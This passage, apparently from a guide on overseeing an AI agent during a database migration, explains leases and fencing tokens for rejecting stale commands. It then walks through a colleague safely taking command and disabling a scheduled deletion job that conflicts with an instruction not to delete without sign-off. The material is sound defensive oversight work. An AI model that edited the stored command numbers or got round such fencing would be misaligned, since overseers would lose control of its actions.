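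With 5 seconds for delivery and processing and 10 seconds for the clocks, a 15-minute lease is good for 14 minutes and 45 seconds.

Leases alone don't stop an old order that arrives late. In a critique of the Redlock locking method, Kleppmann (2016) points out that checking the lease just before sending isn't enough, because the program can freeze after the check and resume once the lease has expired. The network can also delay the order. Kleppmann mentions an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed data for about 90 seconds.

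The remedy is a fencing token, a number that goes up each time someone acquires the lease. In Kleppmann's example, one program gets a lease with the number 33 and freezes. The lease expires, and a second program gets number 34 and writes to a storage server. When the first program resumes and sends its write with number 33, the server itself has to compare the numbers and reject the write, because it has already processed one with a higher number.

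This takes little extra work. In *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems*, Burrows (2006) describes how Google's programmers added similar protection to existing file servers by attaching one number to each write and adding one condition to the server.

In the migration run, the engineer might have had command number 12 and the colleague number 13. Each order would carry its sender's number, and the harness would reject any order with a number lower than the highest it had seen, so the engineer's delayed approval would fail. But a subagent that hadn't yet received an order from the colleague would still accept one numbered 12. The colleague should therefore first send a harmless order, such as a status request, to every component that takes orders. Burrows describes an alternative in which the component checks the number against the lock service's current records.

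The cleanup would run in any case. The old host accepted it on Monday, so it isn't a new order to the harness, and the scheduler will run it at two o'clock without comparing any numbers. A new overseer therefore has to review what earlier overseers already started or scheduled, as well as block their new orders.

Fencing tokens can't show whether the person in command is right, and they only work if the agent can't edit the stored number. It may be wise to let any authorized employee hold back new side effects without a lease, so that someone who sees a deletion begin doesn't have to apply for command first.

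### From first contact to first command

Suppose the company has numbered commands, and it is four o'clock on Saturday.

1. **16:00.** The colleague logs in to both hosts with a read-only account and sends nothing to the agent. They copy the transcripts, the notes and the scheduler entries to a server that the agent can't reach.
2. **16:10.** They list everything that will happen without another call to the model. The two copy commands are running, and the only scheduled job before Monday is the cleanup. They decide that if they still don't understand it by midnight, they will block it anyway.
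3. **16:20.** They open the cleanup script. It deletes the old copy of every database that the progress file marks as done. That means 31 databases now, and 33 if both copies finish before two o'clock. The script runs under the old host's administrator account.
4. **16:30.** They look for whoever authorized this. A search for "cleanup" finds the setup script that the engineer supplied on Monday. A search for "delete" finds her message from Tuesday, telling the agent not to delete anything on the old host until she signs off. They find no sign-off, and she doesn't answer her phone.

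The colleague doesn't know whether the engineer forgot about the scheduled job or meant to sign off on Friday, and hasn't checked any of the copies. Settling these questions wouldn't change what to do tonight, since the company can just as well delete the old databases next week.

The most direct choice is to disable only the job that runs the script, in the old host's scheduler. Terminating or pausing the agent wouldn't stop the script, and a full stop would interrupt databases 32 and 33. Removing the agent's permission to delete wouldn't help either, because the script uses another account. The colleague could ask the agent to cancel the job, but the agent might misunderstand, and the request would stay in its working context.

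5. **16:40.** Before touching it, they check what depends on the job. The old host has enough free disk space for several weeks, and the company has rented it until the end of the month. The setup script ran once and won't run again, so it won't recreate the job.
6. **16:45.** They take command. The company's access system issues number 13, and they send a status request with that number to the harness and both subagents. The harness software answers without calling the model. Any order that still carries the engineer's number will now fail.
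7. **16:50.** They switch to an administrator account on the old host and give their first command, which disables the cleanup job. They leave the entry in place, because it records the original time and command, and add a note with their name and the reason so that another administrator won't turn it back on.

They then reload the schedule. It lists the cleanup as disabled, and databases 32 and 33 are still copying.
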